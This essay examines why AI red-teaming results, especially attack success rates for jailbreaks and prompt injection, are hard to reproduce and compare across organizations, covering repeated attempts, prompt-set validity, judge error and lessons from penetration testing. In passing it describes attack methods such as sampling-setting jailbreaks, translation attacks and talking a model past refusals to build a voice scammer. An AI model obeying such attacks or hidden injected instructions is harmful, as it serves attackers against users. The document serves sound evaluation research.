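# Making adversarial testing of AI models reproducible across organizations

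## What AI red teaming is, and what it means for a result to be reproducible

AI red teaming, or adversarial testing, means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how to make it fail. Developers red-team their own models before release, and outside testing firms and government institutes attack the same models. Many of their published results are given as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counted as achieved. Suppose two developers each report that 5% of attacks on their model succeeded, and a company choosing between the two models asks which is safer.

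The two figures alone do not settle it. The buyer would also need to know:

- what the attackers were after, since coaxing out a rude joke and talking an agent into sending away private files can both count as a success
- who attacked, with what skill, and whether they changed method in response to the defenses they met (an adaptive attacker) or replayed a fixed list
- how many tries they had, and whether 5% is a share of all tries or a share of goals reached at least once
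- whether they attacked the model alone or a product with filters around it
- who or what judged success, and by which rule
- how many attacks there were: five successes in 100 independent tries fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%

These differences are large in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 5. The card also gives figures for the older Claude Opus 4.8. These figures all concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

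| How Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 | Result | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of collected attacks, no added safeguards, one attempt | 0.5% chance of success | not given |
| The same set, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% chance of success | not given |
| Adaptive attacker, coding tasks, no added safeguards | 7.03% of attempts | 23 of 40 |
| Adaptive attacker, operating a computer screen, detection probes on | 5.11% of attempts | 8 of 14 |
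| Attacks by professional red-teamers, web browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% of attempts | 81 of 129 |
| The same browser test, strongest safeguards on | 0.08% of attempts | 1 of 129 |

Two of these results for the same model round to "about 5%", but they measure different things. The 5.5% is the chance that an attacker with 15 tries from a fixed stock gets past the model without safeguards. The 5.11% is the share of single tries that got past the model with safeguards, in a test where the attacker broke more than half of the scenarios. The buyer also can't calculate one kind of figure from another. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers beat that earlier model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more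 than 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

The gaps between developers are wider. In June 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat compared four developers' prompt-injection disclosures and found that no two matched. OpenAI had published a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, for known attacks on one kind of connection to outside services. Google had published no figure for Gemini 3, and Meta's figures were for a separate set of guardrails. Even one developer's numbers can differ between documents. VentureBeat cited a browser rate with safeguards of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's May card, while the July card gives 0.08%, probably because the safeguards had changed.

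### Attackers, targets and failures

The attackers may be people, models or both. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes the results of open competitions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past their safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once, so a success rate from such an event depends a good deal on who takes part. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes an automated version in which an attack model writes the attempts, the target model responds and a judge model evaluates the response. Gray Swan's tool Shade, which Anthropic used for the adaptive tests above, combines automated search and machine learning with human insight.

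Some red teams also imitate people who mean no harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to someone who expressed thoughts of self-harm.

The target may be a bare model, a product that wraps the model in filters and other software, or an agent that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Each step adds ways to attack the system. A scammer can attack an email-summarizing assistant by sending a message with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. In another Microsoft operation, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component, which would have been a flaw even in a product without AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the failures they look for into security failures, such as stolen data or an intruder gaining higher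 privileges, and safety failures, such as hate speech or help with illegal acts.

### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading a safety evaluation the way scientists read a paper, by asking what the testers measured and which claims those measurements support. A red-team result can support claims of three different strengths.

A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets the same result, within a stated margin, when it tests the same system again in the same way. Suppose a team declares a margin of one percentage point and runs 1,000 attacks on a chatbot. If 5.0% succeed on Monday and 5.4% succeed when the team runs them again on Thursday, the result is repeatable.

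A result is *reproducible* if a different organization, following the same stated procedure on the same system, gets the same result within a stated margin. Suppose one team finds that 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and a second firm follows the team's written procedure on the same chatbot and finds 11%. The procedure was to count "harmful answers", but it didn't specify whether to include answers that opened with a refusal and then gave half of the forbidden instructions. The second firm counted those answers, while the first team never had. The first team can go on getting 5% every week, but other organizations won't, because the written procedure leaves out a rule that only the team's members know.

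*Comparability*, the property the buyer wants, means that results from different organizations on different systems can support a claim that one system is safer than another. Suppose the two firms agree on a counting rule and now both find 5%. Two other organizations also both find 5% for a rival chatbot, but they allowed one try per goal, while the first two allowed fifty. Both results are reproducible, but the buyer still cannot use them to rank the chatbots.

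*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four things besides the model that a harm rate depends on: how testers elicit the behavior, the scoring rule, the sampling, and the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. A change in any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. To reproduce a result, a second organization has to match all four on the same system. To compare two systems, testers have to match them across both, or know how each mismatch affects the rates.

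That is hard even inside a single study. Anthropic ran the same 1,130 collected attacks on its own models and on rivals' models. It tested Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public access points, which may include some. Any effect of this difference would favor the rivals, so it does not undermine Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 did best. A second difference probably puts one rival, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a disadvantage. Anthropic warned that Gemini's figure was not directly comparable because the model had been among the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks. A second laboratory could follow the same steps and get the same numbers, but both problems would remain.

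One way around this difficulty is to have a single tester examine every developer's models. Gray Swan runs each new release on its own benchmarks, and in November 2026 it estimated the chance that one attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These two figures are much more comparable than figures from the developers' own tests. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, so outsiders cannot rerun the test from what it publishes and have to trust the firm's ranking.

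*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that organizations can describe attackers in a common way without agreeing on which attacker to fear. This answers a common objection to more ambitious frameworks, which is that organizations worry about different attackers and would be constrained by a shared framework. A common description also makes the disagreement visible, where otherwise two results may rest on different assumptions without any reader noticing. This seems right, but it only partly helps the buyer, who can see why the results of two well-described tests against different attackers aren't comparable but still can't rank them.

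### Testing to discover and testing to measure

Red teams have mostly tried to discover failures that nobody had listed beforehand. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as covering a system's entire "harm surface". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a formal analysis of attack success rates, observes that organizations increasingly use red teaming for measurement as well. Measurement means estimating how often a known kind of failure occurs under set conditions.

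There is a serious case for leaving discovery unstandardized. Bullwinkel and colleagues include "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among their lessons. They argue that benchmarks measure notions of harm that already exist, whereas a model's new ability may bring harms that no one yet understands, and someone has to explore those before anyone can write a test. In their example, the Microsoft team got past a model's refusals by telling it that no user would be harmed, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software to produce a working automated voice scammer. A procedure fixed in advance would probably not have led them there. They add that risk depends on where a model is used, so a model summarizing patient records needs different probing from the same model helping with fiction. Microsoft has since widened the search. *Enhancing AI security through global AI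 red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not treat this as an argument against standards in general. They grant that benchmarks make it easy to compare models. They also list as an open question how to standardize red teaming so that organizations can communicate their methods and findings, though they caution that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. Their own records of an attack include the steps needed to reproduce it. A discovery needs those steps, since a developer can hardly fix a failure it cannot reproduce, but it does not need a second team, searching freely, to have found the same failure.

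The two aims also yield different evidence, and Kaur quantifies the difference. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the odds that its true failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 are multiplied by about 0.07, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. The same result multiplies the odds of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. A single harmful output that others can reproduce shows that the model is capable of producing it, and under Kaur's assumptions no number of clean results provides much evidence about whether the model has that capability. Comparable rates are therefore most useful for failures that are fairly common. For rare and catastrophic failures, Kaur argues that larger fixed test sets soon stop being feasible, and that testers do better with attack procedures that succeed much more often against unsafe models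 than against safe ones.

So measurement, rather than discovery, requires comparable results, but it needs newly discovered attacks to stay useful. Anthropic has dropped an older prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark barely distinguished between them. The replacement draws on attacks that people found in a competition.

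Several groups want comparable measurements to inform their decisions. Developers decide whether a model is ready to release and which safeguards to ship with it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. Repeatability is enough for a developer tracking its own models, but not for buyers. VentureBeat has described attack success rates as something security chiefs can finally base purchasing decisions on. Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. Governments are also working on the methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European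 Union, has completed its first guidance document on evaluation practice.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. Once different evaluators do this at different companies, readers will also want to compare their conclusions.

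### The inheritance from computer security

Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it from the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century to the simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government during the Cold War. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using "red team" for the side that modeled Soviet behavior. The color stood for the Soviet Union, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) notes. Computer-security specialists borrowed the term for staged attacks on an organization's own systems, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending the practice to AI. Microsoft set up its AI red team that year. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the term's meaning in AI "fuzzy".

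In computer security, red teaming is different from penetration testing. A penetration test is an authorized attack on a computer system, limited in scope and time, to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. A red team picks an adversary and imitates what that adversary would do.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a branch of this older practice and should learn from it. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers target the weakest point, whether it is in a model or in the software around it. A team that tests only one of the two therefore fails to imitate a real attacker, which is the purpose of red teaming. The two communities nevertheless work separately. In a review that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 99 AI papers reported the planning stage before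 an engagement or any scanning for weaknesses, and none of the 69 computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component. AI red teaming lacks formal procedures, realistic imitation of adversaries, habits of responsible disclosure and mature tools, all of which computer security has worked on for decades.

Opponents of this view hold that AI differs in kind from software, and that security's framework would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do, and that security has already absorbed the internet and cloud computing. Their argument is persuasive on what to attack and how to plan it, but it gives less reason to expect comparable results. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a traditional vulnerability is usually reproducible, explainable and simple to grade for severity,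 whereas a prompt that draws a harmful answer from a model once may not do so again. AI testers therefore have to report how often a prompt succeeds, while security testers could often just report that a flaw existed, so security's methods may never have had to produce such a rate.

Those methods include three attempts to make testers' work more uniform or more trustworthy. The first is the penetration-testing manual, which sets out the steps a tester should take. Examples include the Penetration Testing Execution Standard and the guides from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Such a manual is meant to ensure that two testers given the same system at least do the same kinds of work on it.

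Accreditation instead concerns the tester. An outside body such as CREST formally recognizes testing companies that meet its requirements, and certification is the equivalent for individuals. A client learns from accreditation that the company has met those requirements, but not how any particular test went.

Financial regulators have gone furthest, with threat-led tests such as the Bank of England's CBEST and the European TIBER-EU. Testers covertly attack a firm's live systems, imitating the real attackers most likely to target it. An authority may then issue an attestation, which confirms in writing that the test followed the rules but does not grade the result.

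## Stating exactly what a success rate measures

An organization that wants others to compare its attack success rate must first state what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examine this problem in detail. Most of their examples concern jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

A medical trial might find that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know how the treatments would work for patients who weren't in the trial, and for those patients the two percentages are only estimates. They would also reject the comparison if the researchers had followed one group for three years and the other for two.

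A success rate is an estimate in the same sense. A team runs some hundreds of attacks and draws a conclusion about attacks that it didn't run. It is estimating the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until the team fixes three things:

- the success criterion, which says what kinds of response count as a failure of the system
- the distribution of attack goals, which says what attackers ask for and how often they ask for each thing
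- the conditions of attack, such as what the attacker knows, which settings the system runs on and how many tries the attacker gets at each goal

In the test, a judge stands in for the criterion and a list of prompts stands in for the distribution of goals, and either can be a poor substitute. The definition can also be flawed. If a team defined failure as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

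Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two probabilities are worth comparing, as two three-year survival probabilities are. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately estimates its own probability. Running more attacks reduces random error, but it doesn't make mismatched probabilities comparable or correct a biased judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that covers red teaming, includes both requirements among its learning outcomes.

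### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to overlook. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for 10, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and compared it with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG. GCG runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the request, and then the model gives one response. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly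 the model picks its words. The researchers drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 responses per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge.

The 0.89 figure is roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, and 0.31 is the share for which a single response did. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that these two numbers can't show which method is better, not that GCG is. For a closer comparison, they suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 of its intermediate strings works.

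They also reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses per prompt at every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. At more random settings, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance per try becomes a fairly large chance over 49 tries. Much of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from the number of tries.

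Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per goal but sent each plain request only once as a baseline. Chouldechova's team gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, with highly random sampling, on Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study. The success rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.88 for the best jailbreak on this model and less than 0.6 for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that gets 50 tries has to beat a baseline that also gets 50 to show that it works better than asking plainly.

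Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, checked whether this still happens at an ordinary level of randomness. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, using the default setting of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One researcher's informal reading of the responses put it at about 42%. By that reading, repetition alone does get past this model's refusals, but less than half as often as the refusal-phrase judge indicates.

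The formula can't convert an overall single-try rate into a 100-try rate when some goals are harder than others, as they probably were for Claude Opus 4.5. The error can be very large. For example, two models could both have a single-try rate of 5%. On the first, attackers have a 5% chance of achieving each goal on any try. On the second, they always achieve 5 goals in 100 and never achieve the other 95. After 100 tries per goal, the first model's rate is 99% and the second's is still 5%.

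Real models fall in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spread can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the prompt did worse than a rival attack when each had one try, but better when each had 15.

Feng and colleagues estimate this spread by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the goals' chances of success per try. Under this model, the share of goals still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many goals are close to impossible. Suppose that 60% of goals are broken within 100 tries and that α is 0.4. Ten times as many tries multiply the unbroken 40% by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, leaving 16% unbroken and a predicted success rate of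 84% at 1,000 tries. Using 100 tries per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 tries to within 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

A success rate can therefore be converted from one budget to another, but only with a count of successes for each goal, which organizations that publish only an overall percentage don't provide. Each estimate of α also holds only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals. The method assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't suit an attacker who learns from each refusal. For such attackers, the arrangement of the tries also matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the Vicuna model, one that wraps the request in nested fiction and one that keeps rewording it. With five separate searches and up to 25 responses, rewording had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32%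 for nested fiction with one response. When each had at most five responses and rewording had only one search, rewording's rate was 16% and nested fiction's was 66%. Because the number of searches also changed, the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

A success rate's label may not show how the rate was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using the common label "Top-1" for two different calculations. The first is the share of goals for which at least one attack prompt works. The second computes a success rate for each prompt across all the goals and reports the highest. If one prompt works on half of the goals and a second works on the other half, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

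The number of tries a test should allow depends on the attacker it imitates, as a later section discusses. To make their results comparable, both organizations should at least state how many tries they allowed, and preferably publish the success rate at several numbers of tries.

### Whether the goals are really harmful

A prompt set has to represent the goals that the success rate is meant to cover. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of use that AI companies' policies prohibit. Submitted once, without a jailbreak, these prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some combinations of model and category. Either the models had almost no defenses in those categories or the prompts weren't harmful.

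Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts were innocuous. One in the "adult content" category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the ten asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate policy proposals for a candidate. A model that answers yes and asks for details has not yet produced anything the policy forbids. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's prohibition, but with prompts like these, that figure is poor evidence that the models break the policy.

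The seven borderline cases make rates harder to compare than the two bad ones do. Any careful reader would drop the bad ones, but two laboratories could reasonably disagree about which borderline cases to keep, and their rates would then differ. A shared prompt list would remove that difference, but it would still be unclear what the rate means.

Testers also often conclude that a model is more vulnerable to one kind of misuse than to another without matching the difficulty of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing scores from a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They make an exception for prompts sampled from real use, because a difference between categories then shows which kind of harmful request the system complies with more often in practice.

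### Errors by the judge

Two numbers describe how good a judge is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that a test can expect to report is

expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the true success rate is 5% and the judge catches 90% of real successes. With a false positive rate of 2%, the expected reported rate is 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%. With a false positive rate of 8%, it is 4.5% + 7.6% = 12.1%, more than twice the true rate. False positives have this large an effect because failed attacks outnumber successful ones by 19 to 1. Judge error can make up a larger share of the reported rate for safer systems.

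Two systems' measured success rates may not be comparable even when the same judge scores both, because one system's responses may be harder to assess. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected measured success rate is nevertheless 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These rates would result if the judge had a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second. A developer that reported only the judge's 80% accuracy would conceal this difference.

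Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models outside constructed examples. In a jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured automated judges' errors directly. They ran GCG against two Llama models and had eight automated judges score the 1,040 responses. One of the researchers also labeled every response under a written guideline and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. For four of the judges, the rates of misses and false alarms can be calculated from the paper's counts.

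| Judge | Labeled successes caught (TPR) | Other responses flagged (FPR) | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 992 (2.7%) | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 of 992 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 6 of 992 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three quarters of the successes, but its overall rate still came closest to the researcher's 4.6% because its false alarms happened to offset the misses. An overall rate close to a human's is therefore weak evidence that a judge works, and validation has to compare the verdicts response by response.

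The judges also disagreed about which model was safer. The two were about equal by the human labels, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, mainly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals by Llama 3 that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The other six judges put the models within a point of each other.

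Some of these disagreements come from mistakes, such as flagging a refusal, and others come from different criteria. A judge that searches for refusal phrases checks whether the model refused, while others check whether it did what was requested or whether the text could do harm. The same scores can also produce different success rates, depending on the cutoff. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

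The share of responses that don't refuse can be much higher than the share that give harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by the search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by the model with detailed instructions, the highest of eight attacks by the first measure and the lowest by the second. When the researchers read the 50 selected responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

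Researchers rarely make their choice of criterion explicit. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

A judge's false positives inflate the success rate more when an attack gets many attempts at each goal. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 87% of the time. An attack with many attempts can therefore be scored as successful even if the model never gives a harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this effect for an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per goal. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after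 the researchers accounted for false positives.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they were right only slightly more often than chance. But people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and the researchers balanced the sample between harmful and harmless ones. The sample therefore leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. In the responses that Wan and colleagues collected, all eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that judges are unreliable on doubtful responses, not that they are near chance across a whole test. Those doubtful responses largely determine the success rate when a system is fairly safe. Voting among judges did not fix the problem, since on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

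Stricter judging is one response. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks for a language model. The method prioritizes avoiding false positives, even if it misses real successes. This suits a test of whether an attack works at all better than a comparison of two systems' safety, because a judge that misses successes makes both systems look safer than they are, perhaps by different amounts.

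### Correcting for judge error

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the earlier example, (12.1% − 8%) / (90% − 8%) gives the true rate of 5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges. Testers estimate the judge's two error rates from a sample of responses labeled by people, then report a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of the paper's examples, with a reported rate of 30% and a mediocre judge, about 200 labeled responses narrow the interval to ten percentage points.

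A ten-point range is far too wide for a safe system. If testers label 200 harmless responses and find that the judge flagged four of them, they would estimate the FPR at 2%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. With a reported rate of 6.4% and a TPR of 90%, the corrected rate then lies between 1.6% and 6.3%, before accounting for any other uncertainty. Two systems whose true rates differ by a factor of three could both fit that range. Measuring low rates precisely requires many more labels, mostly on responses where the attack failed.

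Measuring a judge's errors once and applying them to every model saves work, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology exam questions whose right answers are known. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The correction made the error larger while still appearing precise. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, which the shared error rates didn't account for.

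With separate error rates for each model, the same formula no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when those rates are poor or differ between models. This evidence comes from exam answers, so it doesn't establish the size of the effect for jailbreaks. But the mechanism is the one Chouldechova and colleagues describe, and Wan and colleagues' figures suggest that it affects jailbreaks too, since the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 labeled successes from Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama 3.

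### How much comparison survives

Despite these problems, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared under certain conditions. Their full paper sets out those conditions, but argues that the evidence often fails to support the conclusions drawn from it. They exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure from this criticism. In an earlier version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), they came closer to rejecting all comparisons, writing that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems".

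Kaur accepts the criticism but denies that it makes benchmarks nearly worthless, because a clean result can be strong evidence against a fairly common failure, as in the earlier example of 520 prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues do not dismiss all benchmark results, however, so this argument does not answer their criticism. Kaur's calculation holds for one scoring rule and one way of attacking, and both differ between organizations.

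Some comparisons hold up even with imperfect judges. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing. All eight judges ranked it above GCG on both models, by margins of 58 to 91 points. A comparison can also hold up when the test conditions differ, if it is clear which system the difference favors. Suppose one system fails more often after a single try than another does after 100, on the same goals and with a judge that is equally accurate on both. The second system is more robust to that attack, because the extra tries could only have raised its failure rate.

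Two organizations can get comparable results without using identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different test material but the same definition. Conversely, an identical procedure can give incomparable results, for instance if one developer's training data included the test. Standardizing the prompt list, the judge and the number of tries therefore removes several causes of mismatch, but the judge may still score one system's responses more accurately than another's.

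The argument rules out only careless comparisons in principle, but it rules out many more in practice, because buyers often compare low rates that differ by a few points, where judge error has the most influence. Readers can seldom correct such a comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues note that doing so usually requires very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't enough.

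The success criterion is the hardest part to settle, because human labels depend on one too. The people who labeled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked. Wan and colleagues did the same for weapons and hacking, but for fake news they required that the text could plausibly do harm. A fake story that no one would believe could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other, even with careful labelers in both. Wan and colleagues also found that a written criterion isn't always enough, since a labeler who doesn't know a country can't tell whether a claim about its history is false. Two organizations can't resolve such a disagreement by calculation. They can only agree on a criterion, or each publish its own so that readers can see that the rates measure different things.

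All of this has to happen before the test. If Huang and colleagues had written down what each of their two rates would estimate, one description would have said "within 392 responses" and the other "within one response", and the mismatch would have been plain before they ran anything. A test plan is ready when its authors can fill in every blank in this sentence:

> This test will estimate the share of [attack goals, and the population they represent] for which [an attacker with stated knowledge, access and methods] gets [system, version, settings and safeguards] to produce at least one response that [written success criterion] within [number] attempts. The testers will use [judge and cutoff] to decide whether a response meets the criterion, and will measure the judge's true and false positive rates on [number] human-labeled responses from the same system.

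## Writing the procedure, and what penetration-testing manuals managed to fix

A second organization can learn from a completed test plan what a success rate should measure, but not how to carry out the test. It also needs a written procedure that covers everything from agreeing on the scope to reporting the results. Penetration testers have had public manuals of this kind for years. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) reviewed those manuals and asked testers and their clients what happens in real tests.

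The manuals differ in scope and detail. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), written by members of the security community, divides a test into seven stages and describes them conceptually. Its companion technical guidelines name particular tools and explain how to use them. The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) and Special Publication 800-115 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are also general guides. OWASP's Testing Guide covers only web applications. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a method for checking a web application's security controls at several levels. The higher levels require testers to read the source code.

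Another document, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), requires firms that handle card payments to test their systems. It binds them mostly through contracts, and firms that don't comply can be fined. Version 3.0, which applied at the time of the study, required a vulnerability scan every quarter, and a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the systems. The scans relied on automatic tools, and only vendors approved by the standard's council could run them. For penetration tests, the council recommended methods and qualifications but required no certification, so whoever assessed a firm's compliance had to decide whether the test was good enough.

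### A login page under PTES

Suppose an online shop hires two companies to test its login page, and both follow the seven stages of PTES.

1. *Pre-engagement.* Each company agrees with the shop on what it may attack. Company A covers only the login form. Company B also covers the "forgot my password" page, since an attacker who can reset a password doesn't need to guess it.
2. *Intelligence gathering.* A spends an hour identifying the software behind the page. B spends a day, and also collects the names and email addresses of staff.
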